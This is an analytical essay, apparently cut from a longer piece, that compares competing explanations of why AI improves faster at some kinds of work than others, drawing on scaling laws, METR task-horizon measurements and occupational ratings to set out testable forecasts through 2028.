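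But Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents the improvement as a sign of rapid general progress and mentions no special training. Gemini 3 Pro reached only 623 at medium reasoning effort, so much of the gain came from longer reasoning.

In another case, Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. The breach was unrelated to how easy banking or consulting is to learn. If expert-written tasks drive capability, Meta's models should have lost ground to rivals in those professions. But Meta may have bought similar tasks elsewhere, so a fair test would need data on its total purchases.

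Announced plans also let forecasters record scores before the effort begins. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that most people say 60% or 70% of their work tasks involve other people, and he estimates that about 1% of AI tests measure such work. He expects developers to start training models with simulated colleagues. This is weaker evidence than the Meta case, since suppliers may choose a new field partly because they expect models to learn it.

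An experiment could remove the problem by choosing at random which professions to train for. A developer could list ten neglected professions, draw five by lot, and buy 2,000 training tasks for each. At the usual prices, the tasks would cost between $2 million and $20 million. The main difficulty is that training for one profession can help in another. In an experiment that Mercor (2026) published in April, a model's strongest results after training were in medicine, although the training included no medical tasks. The model might also improve in the five professions left out, and the experiment would then underestimate the training's effect.

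## The data-abundance and tacit-knowledge explanations

A model trained on a few thousand purchased investment-banking tasks has already learned from an enormous amount of text about finance. The data-abundance explanation attributes uneven capability to how much such text exists for each task, while the tacit-knowledge explanation attributes it to what the text leaves out.

### Loss and scaling laws

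Developers measure progress in pretraining by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. At 5%, the loss is 3.00. Averaging these losses over many tokens gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

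Scaling laws describe how this loss falls as developers use more data and computing power. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the fall follows a regular curve, on which each further gain costs more than the last. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated the following version from an earlier set of experiments:

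loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.82 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having a limited model and limited data. For Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the model term is about 0.081 and the data term about 0.075. Doubling the data would reduce the data term by 22% but lower the total loss by less than 1%. Halving the data term would take nearly seven times as much text.

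*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced Chinchilla, recommends increasing model size and data in equal proportion. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the two multiplied together, so a developer with four times the computing power should double both. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that computing power for pretraining grows fourfold each year while text on the web grows by 3%. After three years at these rates, a developer following the recommendation would want eight times as much text, but the web would have grown by about 9%.

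Developers can reuse text, up to a point. When Kim and colleagues trained small models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, the models eventually memorised them and got worse at predicting new text. A stronger penalty on large parameters prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. The web would take more than 55 years to grow that much at 3% a year. If the gain holds for large models, better training methods could matter far more than new text.

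Data quality matters too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newer datasets were larger and also more carefully filtered. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

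### Why models learn rare material poorly

A model can have a low average loss and still perform poorly on rare subjects. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many documents in its pretraining data mention the relevant people or things.

Recall can jump abruptly as the share of relevant training data grows. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented 1.28 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their biographies with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, a model with 410 million parameters could recall almost nothing from them. At 40%, it recalled about 80% of the facts. In a run with 320,000 biographies at a 20% share, a smaller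 model recalled almost none even after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss, and a small model can lower it more by learning common patterns than by storing facts that rarely appear. When the researchers removed some biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often, the model memorised more people in total. They saw a similar threshold when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined to facts.

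Larger models need less data to learn a skill, so models may fail at a rare skill for several generations and then acquire it quickly, even though nobody has added any data. The data-abundance explanation is therefore better at predicting the order in which AI will master tasks than the dates. A forecaster who extends a flat trend to 2028 could miss such a jump.

### Three ways to count data

"Plentiful data" can mean extensive text about a task, many recorded examples of people doing it, or large amounts of data that a model can generate for itself. These quantities can differ greatly for the same task. The ratings in the table below are rough judgements.

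| Task | Text about it | Recorded examples | Self-generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a company merger | Plentiful | Few, mostly confidential | Hard to produce |
| Running a gas plant | Little | Many instrument logs | Possible with a simulator |
| Playing a newly invented board game | None | None | Almost unlimited |

A forecaster who counts text would expect AI to master merger negotiations first, one who counts recorded examples would expect the gas plant, and one who counts self-generated data would expect the board game. Unless forecasters say in advance which kind of data they are counting, they can claim any of these results as support for the data-abundance explanation.

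Companies can also change the number of recorded examples. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* cites reports that Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train AI on office work. Such recordings could quickly make examples plentiful for a job that few people have ever written about.

A model can generate its own training data by producing many attempts, from which the developer keeps the good ones. It might play games against itself or write proofs in Lean, whose checker rejects any that fail. Without a reliable check, mistakes enter the training data along with the successes. Self-generated data is therefore most useful for tasks that are easy to verify, and counting it would lead the data-abundance explanation to much the same predictions as the verifiability explanation. To distinguish the two explanations, a test of data abundance should count only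 human records. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-generated text can extend a dataset without making the model worse, and they call this a crucial question.

### The fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss measures how well each model predicts the code, which none of them had trained on. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data.

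Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

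The slow period is hard to explain by pretraining alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from RL. Differences in the amount of pretraining text may still have affected which skills RL could build on. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

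More human text can't explain the sevenfold acceleration in the fast period. If human text grows by 3% a year, the scaling law above implies that the data term shrinks by only about 1% a year. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the blogger gw attributes the acceleration to two years of research that produced results at the same time, after which OpenAI could finally use the computing power it had accumulated. Better filtering, private data and self-generated data could also have contributed. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help separate these causes.

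The measurements are also in doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the figures may not be adjusted for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. But that change came with GPT-4o, well before the acceleration.

If the acceleration is real, it is strong evidence against the idea that the supply of human text sets the overall pace of AI progress. It is weaker evidence against the claim that AI advances fastest where data is most plentiful. OpenAI measured loss on code, which is among the most plentiful kinds of data and one of the easiest for a model to generate and check. Loss on rarer material may have fallen much more slowly. A developer could test this by publishing separate figures for fields with abundant human records and fields with few. If loss fell equally fast in both, the number of human records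 would be a poor guide to where AI will improve next.

### Knowledge that people cannot state

The tacit-knowledge explanation comes from philosophy and economics. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is that most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't say which features they recognise it by.

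In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this idea to predict the limits of automation. A conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written, and programmers can't write rules that nobody can state. Autor therefore expected computers to replace people in routine work such as bookkeeping much sooner than in work that needs judgement, flexibility or common sense. His examples of tacit knowledge include how to break an egg over a bowl and how to write a persuasive paragraph.

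Autor also discussed getting round the problem by letting a machine infer the rules from examples. This has worked very well for some of these skills. Computers now recognise faces after training on photographs, and language models write persuasive paragraphs, although nobody gave either a full set of rules. People's inability to explain a skill is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to fail at it. The tacit-knowledge explanation depends on the narrower claim that no available record contains the skill. A model can learn to write persuasively from millions of paragraphs that show the results of writers' choices, but a written recipe that calls for two eggs contains almost nothing about how to crack one.

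The sociologist Harry Collins helps to identify where records are likely to fall short. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser, and found that none succeeded using published articles alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins separates tacit knowledge that people could write down from tacit knowledge that they could not. He calls the first kind relational tacit knowledge. It stays unwritten because people keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that others lack it.

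Bodily skill is an intermediate case. A scientist can write down the physics of balancing a bicycle, but a learner can't ride by following the equations. Collins thinks the hardest knowledge to write down is what people absorb by living in a society, such as how to cycle in traffic, where the unwritten rules vary by place and keep changing.

Each kind of tacit knowledge leads to a different forecast. If AI lags at a task because it lacks relational tacit knowledge, it could catch up quickly once someone pays experts to explain what they do. To learn bodily skill, it would need recordings of movement and touch, or practice with a robot. To learn social knowledge, it might need continual experience of the group, because even a thorough manual would soon be out of date.

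### Workplace context

Much of the unwritten knowledge in offices is relational. The research-grant manager in Toner's example could easily write down which guidance documents are out of date, but nobody has asked. The consultancy BCG observes that employees learn much of an organisation's history and priorities from colleagues and customers rather than from documents. Current models can look things up in company files, but they generally do not update their parameters while they work.

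This affects how to interpret tests of AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are self-contained, so that people and models can attempt them without background knowledge. Real work often depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with an existing code base. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer with little context. Someone who already knew the project might do it much faster, so a model that succeeds at METR's tasks may match a capable newcomer but not an established colleague.

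Some workplace knowledge is private rather than tacit, such as the reason a customer left, recorded in an email that no AI developer has seen. An employer can solve this problem by giving the model access to the email. If a model with full access to a company's messages and files still performs like a newcomer, that supports the tacit-knowledge explanation. If it soon performs like an experienced employee, the knowledge it lacked was in the records.

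### Telling the two explanations apart

According to the data-abundance explanation, a model's capability depends on how many records it learns from, whereas the tacit-knowledge explanation holds that some records omit what matters, however many there are. To test these explanations, a researcher could train one copy of a model on 10,000 additional grant applications and another on recordings of 100 grant managers explaining their decisions as they work. The applications should help more if the number of examples matters most, but the much smaller set of recordings should help more if the applications leave out the essential knowledge. Both sets would have to be new to the model, and the researcher would need to test both copies on real decisions about grants, not on how well they write an application.

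For forecasts, someone also has to estimate how much of a job is unwritten before AI attempts it. One way is to give skilled newcomers all the relevant documents and time to read them, and then compare their speed with that of experienced staff on the same tasks:

context ratio = newcomers' average time / experienced staff's average time

A ratio near 1 would suggest that the documents contain nearly everything a worker needs. If newcomers took ten hours to do work that experienced staff finish in two, the ratio would be 5, and the job would probably depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The newcomers should have done similar work elsewhere, because practice also makes people faster. The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that through 2028 AI will improve more slowly at jobs with high ratios, even where there are millions of pages of documents.

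## The task-horizon explanation

The time a skilled newcomer needs for a task is also the basis of the task-horizon explanation. Most of the evidence for it comes from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Until November 2026, its test consisted of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen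 and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those.

The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for people, h is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β is the steepness of the fall. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

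p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the 50% horizon is h. At other rates, the horizon also depends on the slope. METR's typical slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Because the formula above uses natural logarithms, β is 0.6 divided by 0.693, or about 0.87.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon should therefore be 137 × 0.25^(1/0.87), or about 28 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports a measured figure of 25 minutes. As a rule of thumb, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The same formula puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 40 seconds, but METR does not publish horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

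A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

### Extending the trend to 2028

If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it will be:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(m/d)

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 5 hours, the horizon grows to 320 hours (eight working weeks) in 24 months if it doubles every four months, but only to about 54 hours (less than seven working days) if it doubles every seven. Both rates have some support. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

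In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her own median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that the horizon would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that by November GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that horizon is at least twice what the long-run trend implied for the end of 2026.

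The task horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 7,200 hours by the end of 2028, or more than three years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about 580 hours. The task-horizon explanation makes a numerical forecast, which few of its rivals do, but the high end of that forecast is about twelve times the low end.

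Measuring such long horizons is also difficult. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so forecasters could not have reliably resolved a question about whether a model would pass 20 hours. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

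METR's November update added much longer tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that human times for the longest tasks are still estimates. To test the 7,200-hour forecast directly, METR would need people willing to spend years on a single task.

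### How sensitive the numbers are

Because the horizon comes from a fitted logistic curve, better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. The curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make it slope more gently, which raises the estimate for long tasks.

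The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the model is simply good at the few long optimisation tasks in the public set.

The growth rate is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

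Nguyen and Fithian question whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures they used, their method was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it.

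They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But their result weakens forecasts for 2028, because difficulty could again level off, or rise steeply, among tasks that take weeks or months. A steep rise would make progress appear to stall even if models kept improving at the same rate.

### Why length should matter

The usual explanation for why AI agents fail at longer tasks is that errors accumulate. In its summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR says that agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to carry out a long series of them. Errors accumulate only when the steps depend on one another. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is not a 1,000-hour task in METR's sense, because failing one problem does not affect the rest. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, since each repair can reveal a new fault that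 makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

If a model had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by one horizon:

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

On this model, a task four times as long as the horizon would have a success rate of about 6%, while METR's logistic curve with a typical slope gives 23%. Accumulating errors would also make the outcome of each attempt largely luck, so in eight attempts at a task as long as its horizon, an AI model should succeed about four times. But on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

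Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If task length alone determined the chance of success, that figure should have been about 60%. Much of what makes a task hard for a given model must therefore be something other than its length. Length still predicts difficulty well on average in METR's tests, perhaps partly because longer software tasks also tend to need rarer skills.

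### Where length is a poor guide

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined nine benchmarks, including some outside software. For questions about videos, the video's length was a poor guide to difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly when the video lasted under two minutes and 67.4% when it lasted 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would stay above 50% until the videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. METR then tested GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions for which annotators had marked the relevant parts of each video. The length of those parts also made little or no difference to accuracy. A question about a long video may need no more steps of reasoning than one about a short video.

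On a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the amount the client had paid had no significant correlation with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

These results do not directly refute the task-horizon explanation, because neither a video's length nor a job's price measures how long the task takes a person. Someone who can skip through an hour-long film may find the answer in a minute. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is a more serious challenge because it finds that, on ordinary text-based work, success falls only gently as tasks get longer.

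### Different horizons in different domains

METR's cross-domain study also found that the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions. Horizons in these domains were doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where a model operates websites and desktop programs as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Over three years, that rate multiplies a horizon by about 3.5, whereas doubling every four months multiplies it by 512.

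The levels in that study are now out of date, since the leading software horizon has risen from about 100 minutes to about a working week. The gaps between domains still provide a test. If the ratio between software and computer-use horizons had stayed the same, a 40-hour software horizon would imply a computer-use horizon of 24 to 60 minutes. A computer-use horizon of several hours would mean that computer use had begun to catch up. METR could not say in 2025 which to expect, because computer use was the only domain with short horizons in its data.

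One possible cause of the gap was inaccurate clicking. OSWorld, which had models work from images of the screen, found that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Better vision could remove such errors quickly and produce a sudden jump in the horizon. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking was probably not the only cause.

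### Tasks of the same length

The most direct test of the explanation is to hold task length constant and change something else. METR did this for software by changing how it graded the work. It usually grades algorithmically, with a program that runs tests and records a pass or a fail. In holistic grading, a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough to use. Code can pass every test and still be badly documented or hard for colleagues to maintain. METR found that success fell substantially under holistic grading, although the tasks took people just as long.

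*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) applied a similar standard to tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general capability index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Task length is unlikely to explain both failures, because grading an argument need not take long, even if designing a useful test may take days.

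Results from inside AI companies are also lower than METR's curve would suggest. Assuming a typical slope, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks, and one with a 12-hour horizon about 77%. But OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

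Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that 80% horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He derived those estimates from a general capability index, so the conversion may explain some of the difference. Real research also includes tasks that turn out to be impossible, which lower the success rate however capable the model is. Even so, a difference this large suggests that horizons measured on self-contained, automatically graded tasks are a poor guide to how much real work a model can do unaided.

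### The need for another explanation

Task horizons can follow a steady trend within each domain and still differ a hundredfold between domains. Task length may explain why a model that can fix a small bug cannot yet build a large system, but it cannot explain why the same model could complete hour-long programming tasks but only menu-clicking tasks shorter than two minutes. The task-horizon explanation needs one of its rivals to account for that difference.

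The verifiability explanation fits part of the evidence. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. Verifiability also accounts for the drop under holistic grading. But it does not easily explain the weakness in computer use, because a program can check whether a model has changed the right setting or saved the right file.

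Data abundance may explain that gap better. The internet contains an enormous amount of code but few recordings of people using a mouse in office software. If the shortage of recordings is the main cause, computer-use horizons should rise faster than software horizons once developers collect more of them, as Meta has reportedly begun to do by recording its employees. If developers' attention is the main cause, the gap should narrow first at companies that buy the most training environments for computer use, even if they collect no new recordings.

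## Where the forecasts conflict, and which explanation commits itself most

Supporters of several explanations can account for AI's weakness in computer use now that they know about it. A fairer comparison requires forecasts made in advance about the same kinds of work. The table below shows what each explanation implies for nine kinds of work through 2028. "Fast" means the explanation gives a reason to expect rapid progress, and "slow" means it gives a reason to expect a lag.

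The entries are judgements, and supporters of the explanations might dispute some of them. The data-abundance column covers only human records, not data that models generate for themselves. Entries in the commercial-effort column are "fast" only where there is evidence that developers already spend money or compete. "Clinical outcomes" means choosing care that leaves patients better off, not answering medical exam questions.

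| Kind of work | Verifiability | Data abundance | Tacit knowledge | Task horizon | Commercial effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Fast: a program checks every step | Slow: far less Lean code than ordinary mathematics | Fast: every step is explicit | No commitment: proofs vary in length | Fast: developers compete in mathematics |
| Informal proof | Slow: experts must read it | Fast: centuries of papers and textbooks | No commitment: proofs are in print, false starts are not | No commitment: proofs vary in length | Fast: developers compete in mathematics |
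| Legal judgment | Slow: experts disagree | Fast: centuries of published cases | Slow: lawyers learn it in practice | Fast: most questions take hours or days | Fast: developers hire lawyers |
| Rubric-trained writing | Fast: the rubric gives a score | Fast: text is abundant | No commitment: a rubric states only part of good taste | Fast: a short piece takes hours | Fast: developers buy rubrics |
| Robotics with simulators | Fast: the simulator scores attempts | Slow: few recordings of movement and touch | Slow: bodily skill is hard to write down | Fast: most actions take minutes | No commitment: depends on spending |
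| Laboratory troubleshooting | Slow: each check takes an experiment | Slow: few records of failed attempts | Slow: know-how passes in person | Fast: many faults take hours or days | No commitment: depends on spending |
| Forecasting | Fast: past questions have answers | Fast: long archives of news and outcomes | No commitment: methods are in print, the knack may not be | Fast: a forecast takes hours | No commitment: depends on spending |
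| Clinical outcomes | Slow: results take months or years | No commitment: many records, mostly private | Slow: doctors learn judgement at the bedside | Fast: a consultation takes minutes | No commitment: depends on spending |
| Choice of research questions | Slow: the value emerges years later | No commitment: papers omit rejected questions | Slow: researchers learn taste from mentors | No commitment: choosing is quick, the project long | Fast: developers want to automate research |

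Some pairs of rows are much better than others for telling two explanations apart. These are the best:

| Explanations | Rows to compare | Forecast of the first | Forecast of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability and data abundance | Formal proof, informal proof | Formal proof improves faster | Informal proof improves faster |
| Data abundance and tacit knowledge | Legal judgment, formal proof | Law improves faster | Formal proof improves faster |
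| Verifiability and tacit knowledge | Formal proof, robotics with simulators | Similar speed | Formal proof improves faster |
| Verifiability and task horizon | Robotics with simulators, laboratory troubleshooting | Robotics improves faster | Similar speed for tasks of equal length |
| Verifiability and commercial effort | Formal proof, choice of research questions | Formal proof improves faster | Similar speed for equal spending |

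The first two comparisons are the strongest because the explanations predict opposite results. In the other three, one explanation predicts a difference and the other predicts none, so a forecaster has to decide beforehand how large a difference would count as evidence. All five comparisons also need a common scale, such as the share of the gap between AI's score and an expert's that AI closes over the period.

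### Measuring the disagreement

Two published ratings of American occupations show how far such forecasts can diverge across a whole economy. One is the RL Feasibility Index, which Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink introduced in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They submitted 17,951 tasks to Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model gave zero to tasks that require physical work and scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where 10 is ideal for RL. The index rescales the mean of the eight scores:

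RL feasibility = (mean score − 1) / 9 × 100

The average non-physical task scores 6.6 for access through software, 6.6 for having a concrete output, 5.9 for feedback and 5.8 for how much of the relevant information is available. It scores 5.6 for ease of simulation, 5.4 for how few decisions depend on earlier ones, 5.2 for ease of checking and 4.4 for how alike its instances are. The mean is 5.69, which gives an index of (5.69 − 1) / 9 × 100, or about 52. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, and dishwashers score zero.

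The other rating, from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, measures exposure to language models. A task counts fully if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if the model would need additional software to do so.

Power plant operators and railroad conductors rank high on RL feasibility and low on exposure. Their work involves little text, but instruments give immediate feedback on each decision. Musicians and chief executives rank high on exposure and low on RL feasibility, because people disagree about what counts as success in their work and developers can't easily simulate that work.

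Across 894 occupations, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.91, but much of the agreement comes from manual work, which scores low on both. Without physical tasks, the correlation falls to 0.38. When human ratings of exposure replace GPT-4's, it is −0.10.

The same pattern appears in the share of occupations that fall above the median on one rating and below it on the other, which is about 11% when all tasks count and 35% when only non-physical tasks count. If the ratings were unrelated, it would be about half. Editors, authors and physicists are among those with high exposure and low RL feasibility in the non-physical comparison. A forecaster could therefore ask whether AI will improve more by the end of 2028 at monitoring a power plant or at editing a manuscript.

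Neither rating measures one explanation alone. Exposure tends to be high for work that consists of text, but it is only a loose stand-in for data abundance because it measures how much time a model saves, not how many records exist. For example, a model may easily draft a chief executive's letters even though few records exist of how executives make decisions.

The RL Feasibility Index gives ease of checking only an eighth of the weight. A task that scored 1 for checking and 10 on everything else would still get 87.5, although the verifiability explanation would predict slow progress on it. The index also includes elements of other explanations. A task gets a low score for available information if crucial knowledge is tacit, and a low score for decision depth if it requires dozens of dependent decisions, which long tasks often do.

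These dimensions overlap heavily in practice. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight dimensions. Tasks rated easy to check are therefore usually rated easy to simulate and rich in feedback too. The work itself may have this pattern, or the pattern may come from the model's scoring, if its overall assessment of a task influenced every score. Either way, separating verifiability from tacit knowledge requires the unusual tasks that score high on one dimension and low on another.

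Another weakness is that language models did the scoring. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models, the occupation scores correlated at 0.965 or higher, but models can make the same mistakes. On the exposure measure, medical transcriptionists scored 0.87 out of 1 when GPT-4 did the rating and 0.23 when humans did.

A third rating comes closer to measuring tacit knowledge. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, divided occupational tasks into 99,157 subtasks. They asked language models whether people keep an advantage on each one because it requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement. To test the tacit-knowledge explanation, a forecaster would need a separate answer for each reason.

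### Four tests of sharpness

A forecast is sharp if it names a task, a measure and a date, and rules out many possible results. The next table uses these criteria to rank what supporters of each explanation have published, sharpest first.

| Explanation | Task | Measure | Date | Result it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | A fixed set, mostly software | Task length at 50% success | Any, given a doubling time | A horizon far outside the extrapolated range |
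| Verifiability | Some named problems and fields | Clear for single problems only | "The next few years" | Strategy advancing faster than code |
| Tacit knowledge | Specific examples, such as fixing a home-built instrument | None | None | Success using written records alone |
| Data abundance | A few examples, such as translating a rare language | Loss, which is not task success | None | Rapid progress where records stay scarce |
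| Commercial effort | Whatever developers neglect | None | None | A large gain that no developer worked for |

The task-horizon explanation makes the most precise predictions about numbers and dates. Its forecast for the end of 2028 is a horizon of about 580 to 7,200 hours, a wide range that still rules out most possible outcomes. It predicts much less about which field will advance first. Unless tasks in law and robotics differ in length, it gives no reason to expect AI to master one before the other.

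The verifiability explanation predicts the most about the order of domains. The nine kinds of work in the first table form 36 pairs, and an explanation predicts the order of a pair if its column lists one as "fast" and the other as "slow". The verifiability column has four "fast" entries and five "slow" ones, so it orders 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. Data abundance orders 12 and tacit knowledge 5. Task horizon and commercial effort order none, because neither column has a "slow" entry. Changing a few entries would change these counts, but verifiability leads by a wide margin.

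Its published statements are vaguer than this suggests. Karpathy expects mathematics, code and puzzles to advance rapidly, and creative work, strategy and tasks that need context and common sense to lag, but he gives no measure or date. Wei states verifier's law as a proportion between ease of training and verifiability, which has no exact meaning until someone chooses units for both. His example of packing eleven hexagons is much more precise, because the measure is the size of the outer hexagon and anyone can compare a new packing with the best one known.

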